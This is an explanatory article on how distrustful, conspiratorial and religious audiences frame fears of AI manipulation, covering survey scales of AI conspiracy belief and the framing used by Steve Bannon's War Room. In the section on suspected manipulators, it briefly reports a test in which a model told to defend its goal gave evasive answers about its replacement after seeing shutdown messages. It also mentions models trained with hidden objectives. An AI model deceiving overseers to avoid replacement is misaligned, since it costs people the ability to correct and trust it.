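# How distrustful and conspiratorial audiences frame fears of AI manipulation

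## What distrustful audiences are and what manipulation means

Since chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, populist broadcasters, religious preachers and podcasters in the United States have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) will deceive people, steer their beliefs or put their minds under someone else's control. They speak largely to distrustful audiences, people who doubt that governments, companies, experts and established media tell the truth. Many of these people do not believe any conspiracy theory. The warnings often spread through alternative media, which are podcasts, websites and channels that present themselves as a correction to established news organisations.

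Safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm, share some of these worries and have run experiments on how much chatbots change people's minds. In 2025 and 2026, some advocates of AI oversight (rules, tests and outside bodies that can check, restrict or stop AI systems) sought allies among people who distrust both scientists and technology companies. It is hard to tell whether the two sides fear the same thing, because each uses words such as "control" and "manipulation" in its own way. Most of the evidence about these audiences is American, and results from Slovakia, Germany or China may not apply elsewhere.

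### Earlier fears of the same shape

The fear that a new technique can manipulate people's minds is older than AI. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith described the target of advertising as a man "assailed by demons" that gave him a passion sometimes for silk shirts, sometimes for orange squash. Popular accounts of subliminal advertising went further, claiming that a message too brief or faint to notice would change what people bought without their weighing it. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls the power of such techniques almost certainly "wildly exaggerated". It also cites Michael Phillips, who gathered a large body of evidence in 1997 and concluded that some advertising does manipulate, but that its critics vastly overestimate its influence on consumers.

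Fears about 5G mobile networks concerned bodies more than minds. Some people came to believe that 5G had spread COVID-19, and attackers in the United Kingdom targeted cell towers. The behavioural scientist Douglas Yeung treated those attacks as a precedent in *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), a commentary for the American research organisation RAND. Yeung argued that AI systems cannot explain how they reach their answers, and that conspiracy theories fill that kind of gap. AI was also made and used by institutions that many people already distrusted, such as large technology companies, the military and the tax authorities. As Yeung had predicted, such theories did appear, and *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) noted that they were easy to find on social media. Yeung's proposed remedy looks weaker than the prediction. It was to stress scientific agreement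 and present algorithms as merely reflecting what users want, but distrustful people discount the scientists, and the reassurance about algorithms does not address a concern that some researchers share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, records the worry that one person or a small group could gain covert influence over how highly capable models behave.

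### Distrust, populism, religious suspicion and conspiracy belief

Commentators often run these four attitudes together, and they do overlap. A person can still have any one of them without the rest.

Distrust requires fewer beliefs than conspiracism or populism. Kaur (2026), in *To Silicon Valley, anything could be a 'psyop'*, reported for CNN that most Americans do not want an AI data center near them, and listed doubt about the promised jobs among the ordinary reasons. A resident can distrust a developer because she thinks it is overselling the project, without believing that anyone is plotting or that "the people" should rule in place of the politicians.

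The University of Oslo defines populism as an ideology that divides society into a pure people and a corrupt elite and wants politics to follow the people's general will. The division is moral and doesn't depend on income. Loziak and Havrillová (2024), in *Conspiracy Mentality*, presented a sample of Slovak adults with the statement "The people, not the politicians, should make our most important policy decisions". A populist need not believe in a conspiracy theory. A voter can fully agree with that statement and think the elite does its damage openly, through lobbying and lawful donations.

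A conspiracy theory is a claim that a group secretly plots to cause an important event or development for evil ends. Philosophers disagree about whether the term should also imply that the claim is suspect. In *Conspiracy Theories*, Cassam (2023) describes a neutral definition, under which the standard history of the Gunpowder Plot of 1605 is a true conspiracy theory. The article *Suspicious conspiracy theories* defends the neutral view, arguing that such theories are as good or as bad as the evidence for and against them. Cassam rejects it in favour of a critical definition, under which conspiracy theories are speculative, amateurish and "self-sealing", meaning that believers reinterpret any contrary evidence as the plotters' own work. Cassam adds that some are propaganda and make no serious attempt to explain anything, the worst case being the forged *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*. That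 warning applies to any story about a cabal behind AI that starts to resemble the *Protocols*. The neutral definition is still more useful for discussing fears about AI, because people have already attempted some of what the theories allege. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents attempts to alter political opinions with AI, but finds little sign that they have worked on a large scale.

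People other than populists also make conspiracy claims. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, describes how hundreds of people in Utah protested against a planned 40,000-acre data center. The project's lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had "no evidence", and now faces a defamation suit. In this case a wealthy investor accused ordinary residents of plotting, the reverse of the populist story in which ordinary people accuse elites. Conspiracy belief can also accompany loyalty to a state. Rieger (2022), in *Uncritical Patriotism and Belief in COVID-19 Conspiracies*, notes that Chinese officials openly backed theories blaming the United States for the virus. Among Chinese people living in Germany, those more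 willing to fight for their country "whether it is right or wrong" were also more likely to believe such theories, though only 64 people answered both sets of questions.

Psychologists distinguish belief in a particular plot from conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to explain events by secret plots. Conspiracy mentality is measured by questionnaire and is only moderately related to populism. Mehl, Rief and colleagues (2025), in *Populist attitudes and belief in conspiracy theories*, trace both to a general disposition to distrust, but note that populists identify with ordinary people, while conspiracy believers see themselves as part of a select few who have seen through the deception.

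Religious suspicion is the belief that a spiritual power, usually an evil one, acts through people or things. RAND's commentary mentions medieval metalworkers, whose neighbours thought they were agents of either the ruling class or the supernatural. The two accusations are independent, since a villager could believe the smith served the devil without suspecting the lord of scheming, and could still revere both king and bishop.

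### Frames

*Framing* (Entman, 1993), the classic account by the communication scholar Robert Entman, describes framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. American news during the cold war supplied all four: a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the wrong, and support for the other side was the remedy.

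A frame can consist entirely of true statements. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about an imaginary disease that threatens 600 lives. Subjects chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody, and 72 percent took the certain option. When the experimenters described the same option as 400 deaths, 22 percent took it.

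Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that the frame has influenced the audience. A broadcaster's monologue on AI is good evidence of how the broadcaster frames the subject but much weaker evidence of what listeners believe.

### Persuasion, manipulation and hidden persuasion

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is unfair persuasion, which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), draws a similar distinction between rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons that the listener can examine, and manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason. Deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief,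 is one form of manipulation. Coercion differs from manipulation because it forcibly restricts a person's options. Nudging, which changes how a choice is presented, is also distinct, although philosophers dispute whether some nudges manipulate.

Hidden persuasion is persuasion whose target does not know that anyone is trying to change their mind. An influential school of thought holds that being hidden is what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's claim that "manipulation is hidden influence", then gives the standard objection that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are manipulative even though their targets notice them. Rival accounts therefore define manipulation as trickery, as pressure short of coercion, or as either.

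Hidden influence and manipulation are separate ideas, as the example of a chatbot arguing for a new local tax shows. If the chatbot announces its purpose and cites accurate figures, it is open and fair. If it announces its purpose but exploits the user's guilt, it is open but manipulative. If it poses as a neutral adviser and invents its figures, it is hidden and manipulative by any definition. The hard case is a chatbot that poses as neutral, has instructions to promote the tax, and makes only true statements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influence without the target's "full awareness or understanding", so this case counts. It may not count under a definition that requires bad reasons disguised as good ones. Akbulut and colleagues included this case in their experiments, in a condition where the model had a covert goal but also instructions not to deceive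 or invent misinformation.

They also separate two harms that angry listeners tend to merge. The process of manipulation harms people even when it fails, because it disrespects their ability to decide for themselves. The outcome harms them only if the manipulation changes a belief or an action to their disadvantage. Proof that someone tried to manipulate people is therefore not proof that the attempt affected them.

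### The suspected manipulators

**People who use AI as a tool.** Here the suspect is a government, a political party, a criminal gang or a company that uses AI against outsiders. Zhao and colleagues treat this as one of two broad types of AI conspiracy theory, and give the example of the claim that governments and corporations use AI for constant surveillance. The safety literature describes a similar threat, in which fraudsters use AI to coax money out of victims and political actors use it to spread extremist views.

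**Owner steering** is when a company or government adjusts its own chatbot to promote certain views among its users. Unlike an outside propagandist, the owner has no trouble reaching people, because users already come to the chatbot for advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses an extreme form, in which somebody tampers with a model during development to give it a hidden objective. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established that the method is feasible in practice, and experts disagree about whether security measures would stop it.

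**An AI that pursues aims of its own.** In the other type that Zhao and colleagues identify, AI itself comes to control humanity. It often involves superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Safety researchers have a related worry, that an AI might deceive the people in charge of it to escape their control. In one test, researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that they would shut it down and replace it. The model gave evasive answers about what had happened to its successor. Because the researchers had told it to defend its goal, the test is evidence that a model can deceive its overseers, but not that it would do so without such an instruction.

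**A spirit acting through the machine.** Only religious speakers suspect a spirit of the manipulation. Galbraith used demons as a figure of speech, but a preacher who warns of a demon in a chatbot may mean it literally. On this view, the chatbot's human makers can be innocent, or can have been deceived too.

Some influence happens without anyone planning it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees next, which can have an incentive to make people more predictable because predictable people are easier to keep engaged. Some companion chatbots likewise foster dependence because their developers optimised them for engagement, without anyone intending the harm. A conspiracy theory cannot describe such cases accurately because it requires an intention. Audiences may not make these distinctions. In a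 survey by Zhao and colleagues, most people who believed in human plotters also believed in plotting machines.

### Four questions for any warning

The warnings can be compared by asking four questions: who is accused of manipulation, by what means, on what evidence, and with what proposed remedy. These questions are largely adapted from Entman's list. They omit moral judgment, because everyone who issues such a warning condemns the manipulation, and add evidence, because a frame can be complete without any.

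In the sentence "they are using AI to control what we think", "they" has no antecedent. "Using" implies that AI is a tool of someone else, such as a government, an owner or even a demon, rather than a machine with its own aims. "Control" is far stronger than "persuade". It suggests what philosophers call global manipulation, the reprogramming of most of a person's mind, rather than the everyday kind that shifts one opinion. The sentence includes no evidence and no remedy. Alone, it is close to what Cassam, following Russell Muirhead and Nancy Rosenblum, describes as "conspiracy without the theory", an accusation that rests on repetition. But speakers usually add details that turn it into quite different claims.

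| Who "they" are | Means | Evidence that would count | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government or campaign using AI as a tool | Fake accounts, mass-produced messages | Accounts traced to their operators | Detection, exposure, prosecution |
| The chatbot's owner | Private instructions, slanted training | Leaked instructions, outside tests of its answers | Disclosure, audits, a rival product |
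| The AI itself | Deceiving users and overseers | Tests in which a model deceives without instructions to do so | Limits on building or releasing such systems |
| A spirit | Temptation or false teaching in the replies | Scripture, religious discernment | Prayer, abstention |

Hidden persuasion is hard to detect, so never having felt a chatbot pushing tells a person little about whether it has happened. Suspicion is therefore not foolish, but it can easily become impossible to disprove if people treat a lack of evidence as a sign of skilled manipulation. Evidence from outside their own experience, such as leaked documents or a controlled experiment, keeps the suspicion open to correction, provided that they would accept a negative result.

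The remedies can also work against each other. A listener who blames the owner may want government inspectors inside the company, but one who blames the government would see those inspectors as its way of taking control of the chatbot.

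## How psychologists measure conspiracy beliefs about AI

Psychologists measure conspiracy beliefs with scales, which are sets of written statements that people rate by how strongly they agree. Researchers combine each person's ratings into one score. Two research teams published scales of AI conspiracy beliefs in 2025, one using American and Chinese participants and the other Turkish participants. Their results bear on whether people distinguish a human manipulator from a machine with its own aims. The scales also raise a problem of definition, because a person can agree with some of the statements without suspecting a plot.

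### Blaming humans and blaming machines

Zhao and colleagues ran four studies with 1,897 people. In the first, 300 Americans completed a questionnaire, rating ten statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The statements applied common conspiracy themes, such as mind control, surveillance and election manipulation, to AI. In five of them the culprits were humans, such as governments and corporations that use AI "to constantly monitor individuals". In the other five the culprit was the technology itself, as in "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity". The average score was 3.17, which leans towards disagreement.

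Scores on the two sets of statements correlated at .78, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The two scores therefore shared about 61 percent of their variation. Factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying attitudes could explain a set of answers, pointed to a single attitude, so the researchers treated all ten statements as one measure.

Someone may make both accusations because they think powerful people control the machines for now but will lose that control later, or because they distrust everything to do with AI. The result is surprising at first because the two accusations seem to conflict. If a corporation is using AI to control people, then the AI is not in charge.

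The correlation means that people who agree with one story tend to agree with the other, though they may still be able to tell the two apart. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, which would raise the correlation if all ten statements are worded so that agreement indicates belief, as the published examples are. The model that treats the two beliefs as a single attitude also passed only two of the researchers' three tests of fit. Even so, a speaker who moves from "they are using AI to control us" to "AI is taking control" probably keeps most of the listeners who accepted the first claim.

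### Independence, and whose interests the AI serves

The same survey measured participants' views of AI. Conspiracy belief was higher among those who saw AI as autonomous, meaning able to operate without human instructions (correlation r = .32), and lower among those who thought the interests of AI and humans match (r = −.19). Both relationships are modest, accounting for about 10 percent and 4 percent of the variation in conspiracy belief.

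Two other perceptions made no reliable difference: how well AI solves problems compared with humans (r = .09) and how easily a lay person can understand its decisions (r = .00). The second result counts against Douglas Yeung's suggestion that AI attracts conspiracy theories because it cannot explain its answers.

A survey cannot show that these perceptions cause suspicion, so Zhao and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, an imaginary AI that recommends products in a shopping app. Each person read one of four descriptions, in which ShopWise either needed instructions from users or worked without them, and aimed to maximise either the users' interests or the app developers'. Participants then rated five statements, one of which was that governments or corporations use ShopWise to collect personal information "in order to control society". The second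 experiment, with another 400 Americans, replaced ShopWise with ChatBanker, a chatbot in a banking app that served either its users or the bank. The third repeated the shopping scenario in the United States and China.

| Experiment | Average belief: low autonomy → high autonomy | Average belief: serves users → serves the company |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, 400 Americans | 2.83 → 3.74 | 2.97 → 3.61 |
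| Banking chatbot, 400 Americans | 2.59 → 3.13 | 2.60 → 3.10 |
| Shopping app, 400 Americans and 397 Chinese | 2.73 → 3.43 | 2.70 → 3.45 |

Both features raised belief every time, by between half a point and just under one point on the seven-point scale. A few sentences about an imaginary app made people less sure that there was no plot, but the averages all stayed below the midpoint of 4, so the average participant still did not believe in one.

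It is less clear what "autonomy" means in these experiments. The more autonomous version of ChatBanker could personalise its answers without information from the user, which raises the question of where it got that information. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they presented the threat from autonomy as a privacy threat. Some of the effect may therefore be alarm about personal data, and a robot that worked alone without collecting any might arouse less suspicion. In the first shopping experiment, people who read about a more autonomous ShopWise also thought it served them less, so the effects of the two descriptions were not fully separate. The banking experiment did not have this problem, and its effects were smaller.

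VU Amsterdam's *A sense of threat fuels belief in conspiracy theories* (2026), the university's summary of the research, describes people suspecting hidden agendas when AI "pursues its own interests". In the experiments, however, the competing interests belonged to the developers or the bank. A banking chatbot that works for the bank resembles owner steering in a commercial setting, so this result is better evidence about distrust of companies than about fear of machines with their own goals.

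Americans scored higher on conspiracy belief than Chinese participants, a gap that an exploratory analysis attributed to the Americans' greater concern about privacy. The researchers had predicted that autonomy would matter more in the United States, but they found no significant difference. They had not predicted that whether ShopWise served users or developers would matter much more in China, where it accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in belief, compared with about 1 percent in the United States. Part of the reason may be that the Chinese participants believed the description of ShopWise more readily, since it also had a much larger effect on whose interests they thought the app served. Americans may have assumed that a shopping app serves its developers regardless of the description.

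### Threat to society

Zhao and colleagues think these features of AI encourage conspiracy beliefs by making AI seem threatening. Frightened people look for an explanation, and blaming a hidden culprit gives them one. In the first survey, the researchers measured four feelings that might explain the link: a sense of threat to oneself, a sense of threat to society, a lack of control and powerlessness. Only the sense of threat to society consistently accounted for the relationship between perceptions of AI and conspiracy belief. Participants were less worried for themselves (1.89 out of 7) than for society (2.82).

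The experiments supported this account unevenly. In the first shopping experiment, perceived threat to society helped to explain the effect of autonomy but not that of interests. In the banking experiment it was the other way round. The comparison of the United States and China found it at work in both, and so did an analysis that pooled all the samples. (The published figures for that analysis have the signs reversed, apparently because the labels of the two features changed places.)

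It remains unclear whether feeling threatened leads people to conspiracy beliefs or the reverse. Participants reported both after reading the description, and someone who starts to suspect a plot to control society will naturally feel that society is in danger. Either order could therefore produce much the same answers.

Reading conspiracy theories about AI may also lead people to see it as more human-like. *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories and Societal Challenges*, Zhao's doctoral thesis of June 2026, reports four further experiments with 2,201 people, some of whom read such theories. The first found no significant effect, but in the later ones these readers saw AI as more human-like than other participants did. In the last, the effect persisted after participants had interacted with an AI, and the readers used more personal pronouns during the interaction. If people who hear about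 a plot begin to treat AI as a person, they may find it easier to believe that AI is behind the plot, which would help to explain why the two kinds of belief go together.

### The Turkish scale

Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, built a longer questionnaire, the Artificial Intelligence Conspiracy Beliefs Scale. They wrote 49 statements in Turkish, drawing on conspiracy theories from social networks and earlier studies of people's concerns about AI. Experts in language and measurement reviewed the statements, and the team removed five. In May and June 2024, 788 people in Türkiye rated the remaining 44 online from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

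The team randomly split these people into two groups, then used the first group's answers to find which statements belonged together and the second's to check the result. Thirty statements remained, in five sets, or factors. The team then compared people's scores with their scores on two existing questionnaires. One measures general conspiracy belief with five statements, such as "Evidence of alien contact is being concealed from the public". The other measures anxiety about AI, including anxiety that it will replace human workers.

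| Factor | Number of statements | Correlation with general conspiracy belief | Correlation with anxiety about job replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global control | 8 | .44 | .52 |
| Disinformation | 5 | .42 | .46 |
| Human labour and human intelligence | 7 | .43 | .62 |
| Arms rivalry and world peace | 5 | .46 | .56 |
| Relationships and social influence | 5 | .38 | .56 |
| Whole scale | 30 | .51 | .65 |

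The Turkish scale's correlation of .51 with general conspiracy belief, such as the belief that governments hide aliens, is the best evidence that it measures conspiracy belief about AI. Zhao and colleagues have no equivalent figure because they did not measure belief in other conspiracies. However, scores on the Turkish scale correlated more strongly with all three kinds of AI anxiety in the comparison (.56 to .65) than with general conspiracy belief. Some of this is unavoidable, since both questionnaires are about AI and one factor deals with human labour. But the same is true of the global control factor, which sounds most like a conspiracy theory.

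### Conspiracy mentality and attitudes to AI

One way to avoid the overlap is to leave AI out of the conspiracy questions. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Attitudes Towards AI*, with 298 Americans recruited through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. They measured conspiracy mentality with five statements that do not mention technology, such as the claim that seemingly unconnected events "are often the result of secret activities". They measured attitudes to AI separately, with six favourable statements, such as "AI will make this world a better place", and six unfavourable ones, such as "I am afraid of AI".

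Americans with a stronger conspiracy mentality had more negative attitudes to AI (β = −.22). Each standard deviation increase in conspiracy mentality was associated with an attitude 0.22 standard deviations more negative on average, holding age, gender and eight personality traits constant. Conspiracy mentality explained an additional 4 percent of the differences in people's attitudes. All the factors together explained 14 percent, so most of the differences remained unexplained.

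Agreeableness, the tendency to be warm and cooperative, had an effect of similar size in the opposite direction. Stein and colleagues suggest that trust explains both results, because few people can judge an AI system for themselves and so they rely on how far they trust the companies behind it. They recommend that those companies be open, but add that conspiracy believers might take the openness as further proof. They also write that objections to AI are "not necessarily unjustified".

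Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2025), in *Attitude Towards AI*, found a similar pattern outside the United States. They surveyed 281 people in the United Kingdom and 281 in the Arab world, and those who believed more in conspiracy theories were more afraid of AI. People who thought explanations of AI's decisions were hard to obtain were also more afraid. In Zhao and colleagues' American survey, by contrast, conspiracy belief was unrelated to whether AI's decisions seemed easy to understand. Perhaps opaque systems frighten people without leading them to suspect a plot, although the two teams measured different things in different countries.

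### Whether the scales count researchers as conspiracy believers

One statement from the Turkish team's original list reads "AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans". Many safety researchers expect something like this or at least take it seriously. In *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, an essay on how AI might soon destroy humanity, Growiec (2025) argues that AI's capabilities are growing steadily while nobody understands or can control what happens inside it. The introduction to *Dark Future* itself cites researchers who think AI could outperform human intelligence. Anyone who holds such a view and answers honestly would score higher on a scale of conspiracy belief.

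One reply is that a conspiracy theory requires a secret, malevolent plot, and Growiec's argument involves none. The danger Growiec describes comes from people openly building something they do not understand. By this definition, the statement about ruling humans is a forecast, and agreeing with it is not a conspiracy belief.

This reply clears the researchers but counts against the questionnaire, because a score cannot distinguish people who expect machines to outgrow human control from people who think a cabal has arranged it. How much that matters depends on which statements are in the final version. *Dark Future* identifies those 30 statements only by codes such as GC1 and HUM6, so readers cannot tell from the article whether the statement about ruling humans is among them. It may be one of the 14 that the team dropped after the factor analysis.

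The researchers dropped statements on statistical grounds, if they fitted none of the factors well or fitted more than one. A statement could therefore be kept or dropped whether it was a plain forecast or an accusation of plotting. The experts' revisions did not always make the wording more conspiratorial. One early statement described a handful of people who stood behind a world order controlled by AI and directed humanity "in line with their own interests". The revised version kept the handful of people but left out their selfish purpose, which was the closest the sentence came to an evil aim.

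The scores also suggest that the scale picks up ordinary worry. Women averaged 3.73 and men 3.56, both above the midpoint of 3, so the typical participant leaned towards agreeing. Agreement was lowest on global control. Scores on the whole scale rose with education, from 3.51 among people who had finished only high school to 3.75 among graduates. Conspiracy beliefs usually show the opposite pattern, and Stein and colleagues note that earlier studies found people with less education more susceptible to false claims of this sort. Educated people may score higher here because they have read more about the risks of AI, which is a simpler explanation than a particular inclination to believe in AI plots.

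Zhao and colleagues' published examples are better. Anyone who agrees that "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity" accepts that a deliberate, harmful scheme is already under way. Most safety researchers could reject that statement while still fearing what later systems might do. The example about governments and corporations is weaker, since constant monitoring that infringes people's privacy need not be secret. A participant could agree with it because of newspaper reports about the misuse of personal data, such as the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

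People who accept the scales' clear accusations of plotting also tend to accept the vaguer statements. All the statements may therefore measure the same suspicion, but a general dread of AI would produce the same pattern. The neutral definition of a conspiracy theory also leaves some cases unclear. The worry that an AI might deceive its overseers involves secrecy and something like intention. If a machine can count as a plotter, as it does in half of Zhao and colleagues' original statements, that worry could qualify as a conspiracy theory under this definition, and it might be true.

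Better questions could separate the two attitudes. *The Conspiracy Mentality Scale*, a questionnaire about conspiracies in general, distinguishes irrational suspicion from what its developers call rational scepticism. An AI version could separate "AI may escape human control" from "AI companies are secretly planning for AI to escape human control", and both safety researchers and the public could answer it. Experiments that try to change conspiracy beliefs measure them differently. In *Just the Facts* (2026), participants described a theory in their own words and rated their confidence in a one-sentence summary of it.

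Lin and colleagues suggest that government staff could use their scale to identify people's conspiracy tendencies and design programmes to stop conspiracy theories spreading. If the scale also picks up reasonable worry, those programmes would treat that worry as misinformation. Distrustful people would be unlikely to become more trusting if they learned that officials were screening the public for wrong opinions about AI.

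### Distrustful audiences and support for oversight

These studies appear to have reached few of the people whom populist broadcasters and preachers address. No team reports asking which programmes participants followed or which church they attended. Zhao and colleagues' American samples were slightly left of centre on average (3.7 to 4.0 on a scale from 0, very left-wing, to 10, very right-wing), and more than half of each sample had a university degree. Stein and colleagues' participants were more balanced politically, but about two-thirds were men. The Turkish participants, whose average age was 25, volunteered after seeing a link on forums, Facebook or WhatsApp. None of these samples can show how common AI conspiracy beliefs are in any country.

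The questionnaires also leave out supernatural culprits. In Zhao and colleagues' statements, the culprit is either humans or AI, so someone who believes a demon speaks through a chatbot could not record that belief. That person might agree that AI intends to control humanity, and the researchers would count the answer as fear of a machine.

Zhao, Lin and Stein and their colleagues also did not ask whether participants wanted anyone to test, restrict or stop AI systems. The closest items are Stein and colleagues' statements about personal choices, such as preferring to avoid technologies based on AI, which someone could agree with without wanting laws against those technologies.

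Conspiracy beliefs about AI could raise or lower support for oversight. People who see AI as a threat to society have a reason to want rules, but those who think governments use AI to watch and control them have a reason to fear whoever would enforce the rules. The correlation of .78 suggests that largely the same people hold both views. Voter polls on AI rules measure support for oversight, but researchers would need to ask the same people about both AI rules and conspiracy beliefs to learn which reason has more influence.

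## Steve Bannon's War Room and the populist right

Steve Bannon, chief strategist in Donald Trump's first White House, hosts *War Room*, a political programme on the network Real America's Voice. The news site Axios, quoted in AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025), calls it one of the most influential podcasts of the MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement. The questionnaires on AI conspiracy beliefs mostly failed to reach people like its listeners. At the end of 2025, Bannon told Jon Stokes in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* that AI was "the central issue of our time".

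The programme's specialist on the subject was Joe Allen, who had spent about 15 years rigging stages for concerts and sports events. Bannon read his articles in the conservative magazine The Federalist and hired him around 2021 to cover transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to exceed their biological limits. Allen's book *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* came out in August 2023 under the programme's imprint, with a foreword by Bannon. By April 2026 he was co-leading a group that campaigns for AI regulation, according to the summary of War Room's *Episode 5289*. He explained the book's ideas at length in an interview with the podcast Hearts of Oak (2023).

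### The "technocratic elite"

Bannon blames a small number of technology billionaires and executives, whom he calls the "technocratic elite" or "broligarchs". In a 2025 broadcast quoted by Salon, he likened AI company leaders to the four horsemen of the apocalypse, naming Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. He said they wanted money and power, and that they also wanted eternal life because they did not share the beliefs of the "Judeo-Christian West".

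He has also portrayed them as fools. In a broadcast on 6 November 2025, transcribed in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector* (2025), he called them "boy geniuses" who had never accomplished anything and were incompetent at everything except a very narrow area of technology. Such people seem unlikely to bring about what Bannon calls the most radical transformation in human history, but he concludes from both portraits that they should not be in charge. He asked Stokes whether "the tech bros" or the American people would "run the deal".

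This is populism but not necessarily a conspiracy theory, because Bannon does not say that the elite hides its aims. Much of his evidence is what technology leaders say in public. He told Stokes about one who predicted that AI would make all decisions in less than ten years and added, "Let's just hope it's good AI."

Public statements are better evidence than rumour, but these come from people with a financial interest in AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Salon that talk of superintelligence helps AI companies raise money and gain status. Stokes, who co-founded an AI company himself, says much the same about Altman's and Amodei's predictions of mass job losses. Bannon distrusts Altman and Amodei on almost everything else, yet he takes their forecasts at face value. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a forecast wrong, and Acemoglu, a prominent critic of the industry's boldest claims,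 also said that AI as capable as a human might arrive sooner than he had once expected.

Stokes also objects that populists lump together men who feud with one another. The investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, for example, consider themselves opponents of Big Tech.

### Jobs, dependence and transhumanism

Bannon stresses unemployment more than any other harm when he addresses a political audience. He told Axios in December 2025 that favouring the technology companies was "a trap for Trump", because it would lose him the support of the workers who had elected him. In January 2026 a White House correspondent described to Bannon on air the groups competing for Trump's attention on AI. She said the populist group wanted to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*).

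Allen worries more about dependence. His clearest example is the trucker convoy, in which protesters block roads with their trucks. If most trucks drove themselves, he told Hearts of Oak, the authorities could end such a protest by "flipping the switch". Digital money, he argues, would let them track what people buy and cut off anyone they disliked. He grants that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers and that older technology is often less convenient, but he thinks people are freer with older technology because nobody can control it from a distance. His argument assumes only that whoever runs the system might one day misuse it, not that AI is especially intelligent or that anyone is plotting now.

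In Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming*, Allen defines transhumanism as the drive "to use science and technology to go beyond the human". He distinguishes a gentle version, in which people merge with machines, from a harsh one, in which machines replace or destroy them. He argues that both amount to a war against humanity, because even the gentle version treats the human being as something to leave behind. He sees the border between humans and machines as the last to dissolve, after those between nations, races, sexes and religions. This ties AI to immigration and transgender rights, on which many of his listeners already have firm views. It would also make his case harder for people on the left to accept, although he acknowledges that they have their own objection to transhumanism, which is that billionaires are directing human evolution.

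Bannon presents the stakes as religious as well as economic. He told Stokes that the Holy Spirit makes people in the image of God, and that "now this is man doing it". He also said that "we are summoning the demon", a phrase Musk used about AI in 2014. Allen told Salon that he did not think Bannon meant the four horsemen literally. But he thought Bannon was being more literal than Allen himself would be in calling transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit.

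### How much of this is about manipulation

Bannon says little about manipulation of belief in his case against AI. In the broadcasts and interviews described above, he accuses the technology companies of taking jobs and power and of offending God, but he does not accuse chatbots of changing anyone's mind. Stokes's article does discuss the values that companies train into chatbots, but that worry is Stokes's rather than Bannon's.

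Other critics on the right had similar priorities. Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* (2026) quotes 12 media figures who criticised AI or data centers between April and June 2026. Six mentioned jobs or the replacement of people, and four mentioned surveillance. None said that AI would change what people believe. The influencer Mike Cernovich came closest when he accused technology companies of using "populist messaging" to keep their profits, but that is a complaint about public relations. Media Matters, a left-leaning group, chose the quotations for an article partly about data centers, so the sample probably overstates complaints about water and electricity. Even so, a widespread fear of persuasive chatbots would probably have appeared in it.

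Allen says much more about manipulation. He told Hearts of Oak that people feel in control of their phones and apps because nobody orders them to buy a particular meal or plane ticket. But he said propaganda has already "put the desires into people's minds" on behalf of the companies and governments that the systems serve. He thought this might make the United States more dangerous than China, where the control is obvious.

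Allen's account of AI begins with social isolation. He argued that people who have lost their ties to one another are easier to influence, and that companies or governments can monitor what they say online. AI then makes it easy to tailor messages to each group or person. He predicted that people would eventually form relationships with an AI without knowing it was one. This would be hidden persuasion, but in 2023 Allen thought AI was mostly making ordinary propaganda more efficient.

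Allen supported this by citing Barack Obama's rhetoric, which he said was built on mass data mining. By analogy, he said he could manipulate his interviewer more easily if he could watch him at home every day. These points make the method plausible but don't show how much it changes people's minds.

The claim about planted desires is especially hard to test because, if feeling free is part of the illusion, nothing people report about their own choices could count against it. Allen added that control systems may be easier to create in a divided society "even as it looks like opposition", which could cast suspicion on any protest movement, including his own. He feared that something was manoeuvring left and right into hating each other, but said he did not know how intentional this was.

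### Allen, Alex Jones and the conservatives in between

Allen places himself between two groups on the right. He told Salon that people on the fringe, such as the broadcaster Alex Jones, take the singularity "entirely too seriously". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI becomes able to improve itself and its progress runs out of control. The other group is the "normie-cons", ordinary conservatives who don't know or don't care about the technology. Allen sees large numbers of traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims between these groups who are deeply apprehensive.

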